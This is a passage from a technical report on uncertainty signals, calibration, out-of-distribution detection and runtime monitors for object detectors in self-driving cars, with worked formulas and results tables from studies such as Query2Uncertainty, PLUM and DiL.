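Ensembles and dropout sampling both produce several lists of boxes, and software has to work out which boxes belong to the same object. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested six-network ensembles and six-run dropout sampling on nuScenes, a set of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. Traffic cones and barriers often stand close together in these scenes, and the grouping step merged neighbouring ones. The ensemble lowered the camera detector's mAP from 38.3 to 33.2.

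The third method has the network predict its own variance for each box coordinate. Training then uses this loss:

L = (y − μ)² / 2σ² + (log σ²) / 2

where y is the true coordinate, μ the predicted one and σ² the predicted variance. Suppose the prediction is 1 metre off. A standard deviation of 0.2 metres gives a loss of 10.9 because the network was far too sure. One of 5 metres gives 1.6. The loss is lowest, at 0.5, for a standard deviation of 1 metre, which equals the actual error. Over many examples, the network therefore learns to predict large variances where its errors tend to be large.

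Predicted variances need only one run, but the engineer has to change the detector's output layers and loss and then retrain it. These variances capture aleatoric uncertainty. Because the network learns them from its errors on training data, they may be wrong for kinds of objects missing from that data. Error propagation, a less common method, approximates the variance in each layer and propagates it to the output in a single run.

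### Signals for a finished detector

A carmaker that buys a detector from a supplier may be unable to retrain it. Several methods learn from the detector's behaviour on labelled images without changing its weights.

The saliency methods Grad-CAM and ODAM use gradients with respect to feature maps. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) uses gradients with respect to the weights. The method treats a detection as the correct answer and calculates how strongly training would then change the weights. The gradient is small if the candidate boxes around a car closely match the final box, and larger if they are scattered or have middling scores. The calculation includes only candidates for the same object, because otherwise it would penalise correct boxes elsewhere in the image.

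For YOLOv3, the researchers compute six gradients per box, from two layers and three parts of the loss, and summarise each in six numbers, such as its maximum and mean. A small classifier, trained on labelled boxes, converts these 36 numbers into a probability that the detection is correct.

*MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020) uses the duplicate boxes that non-maximum suppression deletes. A detection is more likely to be correct if many candidates were in the same place. MetaDetect counts the duplicates, measures how much their positions and scores vary, and adds the box's size, shape and class probabilities, for a total of 46 measures plus one for each class. One model uses these measures to predict whether the IoU with a real object is at least 0.5, and another predicts the IoU itself. With YOLOv3 on KITTI, a set of street scenes, the spread of the candidates' scores correlated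 slightly better with the true IoU than the detector's own score did (0.84 against 0.82). MetaDetect needs no extra detector runs, but a detector that outputs a single box per object, such as YOLO26, has no duplicates for it to measure.

Riedlinger and colleagues compared these signals on YOLOv3 by their AUROC for telling correct detections from false ones:

| Signal | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
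| Detector's own score | 0.838 | 0.965 |
| Dropout sampling, 30 runs | 0.896 | 0.976 |
| Gradient-based scores | 0.881 | 0.980 |
| MetaDetect | 0.872 | 0.982 |
| All three signals combined | 0.916 | 0.986 |

On the street scenes, the detector's own score left little room for improvement. Combining the signals worked best on both datasets, so they contain partly different information. Gradient-based scores take about as many calculations as dropout sampling, so MetaDetect offers the best balance between performance and computation on KITTI. However, Schubert and Rottmann worked on both methods, and the classifiers were trained on images from the same dataset as the test images. Riedlinger and colleagues call for extensive tests under changed conditions before anyone relies on such signals in a car.

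Another option is to alter the object and check whether the detection changes. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sahu, Sural and colleagues, 2025) changes the hue, saturation or brightness of each detected object and runs the detector again. The signal is a weighted sum of the variances in the score and the box. The detector should still recognise a car in a different colour, so a large variance suggests that the detection depends on superficial features. In street images, the score varied about four times as much for false detections as for correct ones, and the height of the box about eleven times as much. The method ran at 5 frames per second with the largest version of YOLOv8.

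### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to the detector's output and uses labelled images to set the size of that margin. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a whole detection by setting the confidence threshold, enlarging the boxes and replacing each class label with a list, such as "pedestrian or cyclist".

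To set the margin around the boxes, the engineer first chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of an image's real objects that stick out of their enlarged boxes. The engineer also chooses a limit α for the average loss, say 0.05. The margin λ is the smallest one that satisfies

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on the i-th of n calibration images. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. With 99 calibration images, the losses may add up to at most 4, because (4 + 1) / 100 = 0.05.

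The expected loss on a new image is guaranteed to be at most α if the calibration images and the new image are independent draws from the same distribution, the detector has not learned from the calibration images, and the loss never rises as the margin grows. This expectation is an average over possible calibration sets and new images, so the loss on a particular image can exceed α. If 4% of a car's images come from unlit roads, an α of 5% could hold even if every object on those roads stuck out of its box.

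Andéol and colleagues set the confidence threshold first, since the margins and class lists depend on which boxes remain. Limits of 5% each for position and class give a joint limit of 10%. They calibrated on 2,500 COCO images and tested on another 2,500. In the best settings for the DETR detector, the measured joint loss was between 8.3% and 10.0%, as intended.

The guarantee can make the output too vague for a planner to use. With a rule that matched objects to boxes by both position and class, the 10% limit enlarged the boxes to about 1.4 times their original width and height, and the lists averaged 8.7 classes. With a 20% limit, the boxes hardly grew and the lists averaged 0.9 classes, so some were empty. The guarantee also does not cover false detections.

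Driving data fit the assumption poorly, because successive video frames resemble one another and so are not independent, and a change in the weather changes the distribution. Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested conformal prediction under simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur, though with classifiers rather than object detectors. Their system can also decline to answer, and its rate of doing so rose from 13.5% to 63.4% as conditions worsened. The lists were supposed to contain the true class at least 90% of the time, but for LiDAR-style point clouds the paper reports only that the figure stayed above 84.5%.

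The methods place different demands on an engineer:

| Method | Retraining | Labelled images after training | Extra work while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | Only if the detector lacks dropout layers | Not required | 10 to 50 runs |
| Ensemble | Yes, several networks | Not required | One run per network |
| Predicted variances | Yes | Not required | Very little |
| Gradient-based scores | No | To train a classifier | Partial backward pass for each box |
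| MetaDetect | No | To train a small model | Little |
| ObjectTransforms | No | To set weights and thresholds | Repeated runs |
| Conformal prediction | No | To set margins | Very little |

### Calibration

Suppose a planner slows down whenever the probability of a pedestrian ahead exceeds 20%. This rule works as intended only if the detector's scores agree with how often it is right. Detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) measures the disagreement. It groups detections by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its precision:

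D-ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |s_b − π_b|

where n_b is the number of detections in group b, n the total, s_b the average confidence and π_b the precision. Here is an invented example with 100 detections:

| Confidence | Detections | Correct | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.10. A detector can have a low error even if its scores are uninformative. Since 41 of the 100 detections are correct, a detector that gave all of them a confidence of 0.41 would have an error of zero, but its scores would be the same for correct and false detections.

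An engineer can correct the scores afterwards with labelled images. Temperature scaling converts each confidence p into its log-odds, ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)), divides that by a number T, and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, the scores in the example become 0.40, 0.55 and 0.75. The top score is now closer to its precision of 0.7, but the lowest has moved away from 0.3, and the total error is still 0.10.

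Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. Multiplying by 0.5 and subtracting 0.5 changes the scores to 0.28, 0.43 and 0.65 and reduces the error to 0.03. If all classes use the same settings, neither correction changes the order of the scores, so neither improves AUROC.

The small classifiers behind gradient-based scores and MetaDetect also produce calibrated probabilities. On KITTI, Riedlinger and colleagues measured average calibration error, which weights all groups equally. It was 0.227 for YOLOv3's raw score, 0.014 for dropout sampling, 0.028 for MetaDetect and 0.038 for gradient-based scores. Some of the improvement over the raw score probably comes from fitting a model to labelled detections, which Platt scaling does too.

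### Calibration under changed conditions

These corrections come from one set of images and may not suit another. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors such as DETR and Faster R-CNN were less well calibrated on a shifted set of traffic images and could not identify the shift.

Query2Uncertainty adjusts the correction to each detection. It is designed for detectors descended from DETR, which represent each possible object as a list of numbers called a query. Beemelmanns and colleagues collect the queries that led to correct detections in training and fit a model of how densely they occupy the space of possible queries. On the road, a query in a sparse region suggests an unfamiliar object or scene, an idea that abnormality signals also use. In the version based on temperature scaling, each detection gets its own temperature:

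T(z) = T × (1 + γ tanh(s·z))

where z is the difference between the query's density and the average for the calibration set, in standard deviations. The calibration images determine s, and γ limits the correction so that an extreme query can't distort the score too much. Other versions add density to Platt scaling and to isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve to the relation between confidence and precision.

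The researchers tested a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on ordinary nuScenes images and on copies with ten kinds of artificial corruption. They also trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. Their D-ECE counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to that of a real object, instead of using IoU. These are the results in percent, with a separate isotonic correction for each class:

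| Test | No correction | Isotonic | Isotonic with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary | 8.56 | 3.00 | 2.96 |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.04 | 7.45 | 7.21 |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.11 | 5.14 | 3.65 |
| LiDAR, ordinary | 15.51 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| LiDAR, corrupted | 22.49 | 7.08 | 6.90 |

Density reduced the remaining error by 29% in the move to Singapore, but by only about 3% on corrupted data, where the error stayed more than twice as high as on ordinary data. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary correction for each class. Under corruption, only the standard versions with one correction for all classes performed close to the uncorrected detector, although Beemelmanns and colleagues write this of standard corrections in general. A simpler density model cut the extra computing time from 9 milliseconds to 0.6, but it left the camera detector's error under corruption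 at 7.43%, almost the same as without density.

The method helped more with the LiDAR detector's position uncertainty. If the detector gives an 80% range for each object's centre, 80% of the centres should fall inside their ranges. On corrupted LiDAR data, the stated and actual percentages differed by an average of 5.3 points with temperature scaling and 4.0 with density added.

Dropout sampling and ensembles were calibrated slightly worse than the uncorrected detector in these tests, with calibration errors of 9.5% and 9.1% for the camera on ordinary data. Riedlinger and colleagues got much better results with dropout, but they used labelled detections to learn how to interpret its outputs. Beemelmanns and colleagues instead averaged the scores of the grouped boxes.

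### Objects without a box

The main objection to all these signals is that they describe only the boxes a detector outputs. The half-hidden pedestrian in the street scene has no box, so there is no entropy, variance or calibrated score for her. D-ECE also counts only detections, so a detector that missed half the pedestrians could still have a D-ECE of zero.

One response is to keep more boxes and use uncertainty to remove the false ones. Riedlinger and colleagues kept KITTI boxes with scores as low as 0.0001 and chose among them with different signals. The test images contained 1,152 pedestrians. Missing no more than 50 of them meant accepting about 1,200 false detections with the detector's score, between 600 and 700 with dropout sampling or gradient-based scores, and about 450 with all three signals combined. The detector's score did best when misses and false detections counted equally,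 so the benefit of the other signals depends on treating a missed pedestrian as the worse error.

Sahu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they lowered the confidence threshold and removed detections that changed too much under recolouring:

| Confidence threshold | Uncertainty filter | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | None | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.01 | None | 4,818 | 1,864 |
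| 0.01 | Strict | 3,719 | 685 |
| 0.01 | Looser | 4,156 | 908 |

With the looser filter, the detector found 807 more objects than at the usual threshold and made slightly fewer false detections. The researchers appear to have tuned the filter on the test images, so the gain may be smaller on new images. This approach might recover the half-hidden pedestrian if the detector discarded her box for its low score, but it can't recover an object with no remaining candidate box.

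Conformal prediction can also be applied to whole images. One of Andéol and colleagues' losses is 1 if an image has fewer predicted boxes than real objects and 0 otherwise. With this loss limited to 2% on average, DETR had too few boxes in 1.9% of test images, but it output an average of 26 boxes per image. The loss doesn't depend on location, so an extra box on the parked van could make up for the missing box on the pedestrian. The later step for position includes her, because it matches every real object to a box. But if the nearest box is the van's, it can only cover her by enlarging that box. The method also uses the same setting for all images, so it can't warn that the current frame is worse than usual.

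A runtime monitor that reads the detector's internal values can assess a whole frame, even one without boxes. A signal could also score places instead of detections. In RetinaNet, dropout sampling could measure how much the class scores vary at each anchor across the image, including where no box appears. False alarms would be a serious problem, because a rate of one in 10,000 across RetinaNet's 163,206 candidates would wrongly mark about 16 places in every frame. The signal would also fail to mark an undetected pedestrian if every dropout run gave her the same low score.

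## Abnormality: inputs unlike the training data

Several networks trained on the same streets can all mistake a deer for a cyclist, and because they agree, the uncertainty signal stays low. An abnormality signal instead measures how close new data are to the training data (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2023, *A Holistic View of Perception in Intel. Vehicles*). An input from a different source or of a different kind than the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), but researchers use the term for very different things.

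### What counts as abnormal

The clearest case of an abnormal input is an object of a class the detector never learned, such as the deer. *Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed et al., 2025) gives the further examples of a dead animal on the road, an object that has fallen from a building in a narrow street, and a heavy piece of metal that a detector mistakes for litter.

Familiar objects can also appear under unfamiliar conditions. Fog, heavy rain or a damaged sensor changes the image of a car, but "car" is still the right label. Researchers call this covariate shift.

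In other scenes, the image is clear and every object belongs to a class the network was trained on, but the arrangement is unusual, such as a car on its roof or a pedestrian lying in the road. In heavy occlusion, most of an object is hidden, like the pedestrian behind the parked van. Street images usually include many partly hidden people, so an image of one may be difficult without being OOD. In an attack, someone deliberately alters the input to make the network fail with high confidence.

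*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) divides the out-of-distribution inputs used in research into new classes, covariate shift and attacks. AlRegib and Prabhushankar's list of novel data includes new classes and corrupted, noisy and adversarial data. Neither list mentions unusual arrangements or occlusion, so a signal can do well in tests based on these definitions without being tried on such scenes.

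The boundary of OOD is also partly a choice. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of an image classifier in three steps, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. After the first step, the classifier was still right about four out of five images, and there is no way to tell from the images alone whether they should count as OOD. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) counts images with more than 10% rain as OOD because the performance of its YOLO detector began to fall at that point. The same rule would give a different threshold for a detector that coped better with rain.

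### Distance from the training features

One way to measure unfamiliarity is to compare an object's features with those of the training objects. Suppose the training pedestrians average 3 on one feature and 5 on another, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Object A has the values 4 and 5, and object B has 3 and 7. A is the more unusual pedestrian because it is two standard deviations from the average and B is only one, even though B is farther away in plain distance (2 versus 1).

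The Mahalanobis distance makes this correction for all features at once:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of the object's features, μ is the average for a class, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the two features in the example are uncorrelated, d² is 4 for A and 1 for B. A monitor computes the distance to each class in the training data and keeps the smallest, because a familiar object needs to resemble only one of them.

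Nearest-neighbour scores measure an input's distance to the closest training examples instead of to a class average. This suits a class such as "vehicle", because the average of a car and a lorry may resemble neither.

### Energy

The energy score needs only the raw class scores, before the network converts them into probabilities:

E = −log Σ exp(s_c)

where s_c is the score of class c and the logarithm is natural. For scores of 8, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 2,981, 2.7 and 1. They add up to about 2,985, whose logarithm is 8.00, so the energy is −8.00. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, the exponentials add up to 14.6 and the energy is −2.68. The higher energy suggests a less familiar input.

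| Class scores | Highest class probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | −8.00 |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | −2.68 |
| 2, −5, −6 | 0.999 | −2.00 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores, so confidence is the same in the last row as in the top row. The energy differs because it also reflects how high the scores are. Energy takes almost no computation, but it can't correct a high score for the wrong class. If the deer gets a "cyclist" score of 8, its energy is as low as a real cyclist's.

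### Activation ranges

A third family of monitors records the range of each internal unit's values on the training data. Outside-the-Box, one of the methods that Guérin and colleagues tested, stores the lowest and highest value of every feature for each class. For example, three features of the training pedestrians might range from 0.2 to 0.9, from 0 to 0.4 and from 1.1 to 3.0. A new object detected as a pedestrian with the values 0.5, 0.6 and 2.0 would then trigger a warning, because the second value is above 0.4.

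The method needs no threshold, but a single odd training example can permanently widen a range. It also accepts any combination of values that are individually within range, even if no training example had a similar combination. Grouping the training examples into clusters, each with its own ranges, reduces this problem.

Guérin and colleagues found that the training images a network misclassifies are often outliers that widen the ranges. Leaving these images out raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while the precision of its warnings stayed at 68%.

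### PLUM: comparing a box with similar boxes

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) uses a method called PLUM to apply feature distance to detections. It defines an out-of-distribution detection as a box around an object of a class the detector was not trained to recognize. This definition excludes fog and attacks.

PLUM averages the features inside a box, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and computes its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. It takes the features from the last stage of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts general features. Later layers serve only to find and classify the classes in the training data, so they may discard whatever distinguishes a deer from a cyclist. On driving images, Lee and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.963 with backbone features and 0.866 with features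 from a layer close to the output.

The distance also depends on the box, because small boxes and boxes cut off by the image border give unusual features even for ordinary cars. PLUM therefore ranks each detection only among familiar reference boxes that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the border. If 9 of 999 reference boxes look at least as unfamiliar as the new one, its rank is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01, and a monitor that warns below 0.05 would flag it. In one example, a giraffe that the detector labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96 had a rank of 0.002.

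Like conformal prediction, the ranking limits false alarms if the reference boxes and the new boxes are interchangeable. Lee and colleagues took their reference boxes from training images, which may not meet this condition, but the false-alarm rate was still close to the intended 5%. It was between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group of boxes on the driving images. A single ranking for all boxes gave rates from 0% to 36.6%.

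The main test used a Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K, a large set of driving images. The familiar cases were its 206,339 detections on other BDD100K images. The unfamiliar cases were its 2,382 detections on COCO and 1,312 on OpenImages, two general photo collections. The comparison includes VOS, which retrains the detector with artificial outliers, and SAFE, which trains a small extra network on the detector's features. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar detections that the monitor accepts as familiar when it raises false alarms on 5% of the familiar ones.

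| Method | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | Missed, COCO | Missed, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.775 | 0.792 | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.881 | 0.871 | 57.0% | 59.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.901 | 0.908 | 42.5% | 39.4% |
| VOS | 0.865 | 0.887 | 45.9% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 0.920 | 0.953 | 23.9% | 14.0% |
| PLUM | 0.951 | 0.975 | 24.4% | 13.9% |

PLUM has the highest AUROC, though SAFE misses about as few unfamiliar objects at this false-alarm rate. The unfamiliar objects come from everyday photographs instead of road scenes, so a signal might detect them by the style of the picture. To check this, Lee and colleagues applied PLUM to boxes that contained no detected object. On the driving data, the AUROC for these boxes stayed within 0.06 of 0.5, the value for random guessing, which suggests that PLUM mostly responds to the object. On a set of general photographs,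 the AUROC reached 0.735, so PLUM was partly responding to the background there.

### Degradation manifolds

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) defines abnormality as damage to the image. Its signal should rise when blur, noise, compression or weather degrades the image, regardless of which objects the image contains.

A small network attached to the detector's feature maps converts each image into a point in a new space. Each training pair consists of two different clean images damaged in the same way, for instance with the same blur followed by the same noise. The network learns to place these two images close together and images with different damage farther apart. Because the paired images show different scenes, their content doesn't help the network match them. The resulting arrangement of points is called the "degradation manifold".

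The abnormality signal is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a new image's position and the average position of clean images. A similarity of 0.95 gives a score of 0.05, and a similarity of 0.4 gives 0.6. The engineer uses clean images to set the warning threshold, and may have to reset it for a different camera.

Becker and colleagues tested how well several signals distinguish clean COCO images from artificially damaged ones, with damage that differed from the kinds used in training. These are the AUROC values for the mildest and the most severe of five levels:

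| Signal | Mildest | Most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation manifold, YOLOv10 | 0.886 | 0.971 |
| Histograms of activation values | 0.644 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.659 | 0.789 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.629 | 0.746 |
| Confidence of a RetinaNet detector | 0.529 | 0.777 |

Without retraining, the same signal had an AUROC between 0.942 and 0.985 on the street scenes of KITTI. It did worse on three driving datasets with real heavy rain, heavy snow or dense fog, where the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.91. Adding artificial weather to the training raised that range to between 0.72 and 0.97.

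The signal covers the whole image and doesn't depend on any detection, so it can warn about a fogged camera even when the detector outputs no boxes. It should stay low for a sharp picture of a deer. These AUROC values also measure how well the signal detects damaged images, not how well it detects wrong outputs. Becker and colleagues present the score as a warning of unusual imaging conditions, not as a prediction of failure.

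### Abnormal is not the same as wrong

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the detector's output can be correct or wrong, in any combination:

| | Correct output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The detector draws a "car" box around the car in plain view. | The detector outputs no box for the half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary street. |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The detector still finds the car ahead in thicker fog than any in its training data. | The detector draws a "cyclist" box around the deer. |

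A perfect abnormality signal would flag the car in fog, which is a false alarm if the aim is to catch errors, and would not flag the pedestrian.

Anyone who treats an abnormality warning as an error warning relies on an argument like this:

1. The abnormality signal is high for this input.
2. When the signal is high, the input is usually unlike the training data.
3. When an input is unlike the training data, the output is usually wrong.
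4. This output is therefore probably wrong.

Whether a high signal usually means an unfamiliar input depends on how common such inputs are. Suppose one detection in 1,000 shows an object of a kind absent from the training data, and a monitor performs as PLUM did on COCO, catching 76% of these objects and raising false alarms on 5% of other detections. Among 100,000 detections, it would raise 76 correct warnings and about 5,000 false ones, so only 1.5% of its warnings would concern an unfamiliar object.

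Outputs on unfamiliar inputs are usually wrong when the input shows a new class of object. If a detector was never trained on deer, for example, every label it was trained on is wrong for a deer. Under covariate shift, whether outputs are usually wrong depends on how severe the shift is. In the brightness test, most answers remained correct through the first two steps.

A car that continues normally because the abnormality signal is low relies on the further assumption that the detector's outputs on familiar inputs are usually right. This may be true on average, but the detector can still make many errors. The detectors that Miller and colleagues studied missed about 30% of the objects in COCO, even though they had been trained on those classes.

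### Guérin and colleagues' objection

Guérin and colleagues argue that a runtime monitor should be judged by whether it catches the network's errors, and that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is only a substitute for this. They call the inputs that a particular network gets wrong "out of model scope". Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, even though the same inputs are OOD for both.

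One study tested how well out-of-distribution (OOD) detection could substitute for detecting a classifier's errors. It simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every other one, on combinations of 27 OOD datasets and two image classifiers. In the tests with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It missed the rest because they occurred on familiar images. It did worse with covariate shift and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the classifier had labeled correctly.

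They also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on the goal. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead in finding OOD images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based aircraft landing, also distinguishes errors from OOD inputs and calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for error detection.

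These experiments used image classifiers, which give an answer for every image. Detectors can also miss objects, so their share of errors on familiar inputs may well be larger.

The objection is convincing about how to evaluate monitors, but it doesn't make OOD signals useless. Guérin and colleagues point out that most OOD methods can serve as error monitors without modification, and they recommend including OOD images when testing for errors.

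OOD signals have an advantage when nobody has examples of the failure. A monitor trained on objects that a detector has missed, an approach tested later in this report, can learn only from misses that someone has labelled. Measuring how far an input is from the training data requires no such examples, such as pictures of a deer that the detector missed. An unfamiliar scene can also justify caution before anything goes wrong. For example, a car might slow down in thick fog even though it has found every object so far.

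There is some evidence that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and failure prediction complement each other. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a robot monitor that combines them and performed better than either did alone. The OOD part detected unfamiliar situations that might lead to failure later, and the failure part detected subtle problems at critical moments. The robot was not a car, so this is better evidence for combining the signals than for any particular gain in driving.

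### Familiar objects in the OOD benchmark

The standard OOD benchmark for object detectors, introduced with VOS and used by Lee and colleagues for the results above, has flaws even as a test of OOD detection alone. It assumes that its OOD photographs contain no objects from the classes the detector was trained on, so it counts every detection on them as unfamiliar.

Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, found that about 13% of the objects detected in these photographs do belong to classes the detector was taught. If the detector correctly finds a car in one of them and the monitor accepts it, the benchmark records an error. Some supposedly familiar images also contain penguins or camels, and the benchmark records a false alarm if the monitor rejects a box around one. Counting these rejections as false alarms can push engineers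 towards a more lenient threshold.

Wu and colleagues conclude that existing methods perform better than their published scores. As a rough estimate, if 13% of the "unfamiliar" detections are really familiar and score like other familiar objects, a perfect signal would get an AUROC of only 0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.935. It would also appear to miss 12% of the unfamiliar objects at a 5% false-alarm rate. Under the same assumption, removing the mislabelled detections would raise energy's AUROC on COCO from 0.775 to about 0.82.

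PLUM's scores of 0.951 and 0.975 exceed that supposed maximum. Either fewer than 13% of the detections in that test were familiar objects, or PLUM also gave low ranks to ordinary cars and people because they were in a different kind of photograph. The second would inflate its scores. Correcting a benchmark can lower a method's standing as well as raise its score. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which VOS lost most of its advantage once the familiar and unfamiliar objects both came from COCO.

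Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, removed the overlapping images, first using their labels and then by inspecting the rest by hand. They found people and parts of people in the OOD photographs, and dining tables where only the cutlery and food had labels.

Their larger criticism concerns objects the detector misses. A Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K detected nothing in 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO ones. These images have no effect on the benchmark's AUROC, which covers only boxes the detector drew. If the detector misses a group of camels and draws a false "car" box elsewhere, a monitor that rejects the false box gets full credit.

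Montoya and colleagues measured how many of the labelled unfamiliar objects each method found. With detectors trained on BDD100K, methods that use the class scores found about 3% of them on average, and methods that use only internal features found about 9%. Objects that resembled the classes the detectors were trained on were easier to find (about 14% in tests with detectors trained on general photographs), but the detectors also mistook them for those classes more often.

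### Giving the deer a box

The low figures partly reflect what the methods were built to do. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that VOS aims to ensure that every box the detector draws contains an object from a class it was trained on. VOS does not focus on finding unfamiliar objects, although it did increase the number of boxes on images of them by 25% with BDD100K.

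Wu and colleagues' own remedy goes further in removing boxes by retraining the detector to treat objects that resemble its training classes as background. This reduced false detections on OOD images by 91% for a YOLO model trained on BDD100K. The method would suit a system in which a false "cyclist" is the main danger, but it could cause a car approaching a deer to detect no obstacle instead of a mislabelled one.

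Taha and colleagues instead train a detector to label each object "harmful" or "harmless", whatever its class, using camera and LiDAR data. In training, an object counts as harmful if enough of its base lies in a zone ahead of the car. The zone turns with the steering, and its length is a minimum safe distance plus the distance the car would travel in two seconds at its current speed.

A deer in the car's path could then get a useful label even if the detector has no class for deer. But the rule considers only position, so it labels an empty plastic bag in the lane as harmful, just as it would a block of metal. Taha and colleagues trained and tested the detector on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, and report that it found objects of classes that weren't in its training data. The detector still has to detect that an object is there, and tests in simulation can't show how often it would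 do so on a real road.

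## Using an explanation to find objects the detector missed

To get a saliency map for a missed pedestrian, an engineer normally has to draw the box that the detector left out. A monitor can avoid this step by mapping the detector's response to objects of any kind across the whole image, then checking for strong responses outside the detector's boxes.

Such monitors look for inconsistencies within the detector. Suppose an intermediate layer responds strongly to a spot on the pavement, but the detector outputs no box there. That layer usually responds strongly to objects, so a later step has probably discarded one. This check requires access to the detector's internal values, but no labels or second sensor.

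Some inconsistency is normal, however, because the classifier is meant to reject most of the regions it receives. A monitor therefore has to distinguish the few wrongly rejected objects from the many rejected patches of background.

### Missed traffic signs

In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) built an early monitor of this kind for driving. They observed that when a traffic-sign detector missed a sign, its feature maps usually still responded strongly at the sign's position. The maps also responded strongly in places without a sign.

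The monitor marks the regions with strong responses and ignores those where the detector has already drawn a box. For each remaining region, it collects the highest value in each of 4,640 feature channels. A small classifier, trained on labelled images, uses these values to predict whether the region contains a missed sign.

On Belgian road images, the monitor's warnings were 90% precise at a recall of 80%. At the same recall, a separate image classifier that looked for missed signs among the detector's discarded boxes was 49% precise. The monitor's precision was 89% in simulated rain, 77% in simulated fog, and, without retraining, 91% on German images.

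The recall figure covers only missed signs that produced a strong response. For the other missed signs, the monitor had no region to classify.

Rahman and colleagues also considered lowering the detector's confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the Belgian signs in normal conditions, 50% in rain and 60% in fog. To bring the miss rate in rain or fog back down to 25%, they would have had to accept every candidate box. A single lower threshold therefore could not work for all conditions.

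### How DiL works

*DiL* (Giloni, Hofman and colleagues, 2025), short for "distinctive localization", adjusts the threshold separately for each image and needs no training. It starts from the layer that computes objectness, which is the last layer before non-maximum suppression in YOLO detectors and the last layer of the proposal network in Faster R-CNN.

DiL sums the candidates' objectness scores. In detectors with a proposal network, it counts only the highest-scoring candidate in each region. A backward pass then computes the gradients of this sum, and Grad-CAM converts them into an objectness saliency map. Grad-CAM tends to highlight every object at once, which is useful here because DiL needs a map of all the objects.

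The score is the share of the map's total that lies outside all the boxes:

DiL = B / C

where C is the sum of all the values in the map and B is the sum of the values outside every box.

Suppose the values in the map of the street scene always add up to 100 units. Before the pedestrian steps out, the detector draws boxes around the car and the van, and 12 units lie outside them, so the score is 12 / 100 = 0.12. When she steps out, the detector doesn't draw a box around her, but the map has a bright patch at her position. If 45 units now lie outside the boxes, the score is 0.45.

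An engineer can set the monitor to warn above a certain score, or use the score to lower the detector's confidence threshold:

adjusted threshold = fixed threshold − α × DiL

Giloni and colleagues set α, the "degradation factor", to 0.2. A score of 0.45 then lowers a fixed threshold of 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.41. If the detector had given the pedestrian's box a confidence of 0.45, the box would now stay in the output. At 0.25, it would still be lost, because the adjustment can't lower the threshold below 0.3.

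The lower threshold applies to the whole image, so the detector may also output doubtful boxes far from the bright patch. The supplement to *DiL* proposes basing α on how far the bright patches are from existing boxes, but leaves this to future work. The extra computation is small, about one backward pass per image.

### Results on everyday and retail images

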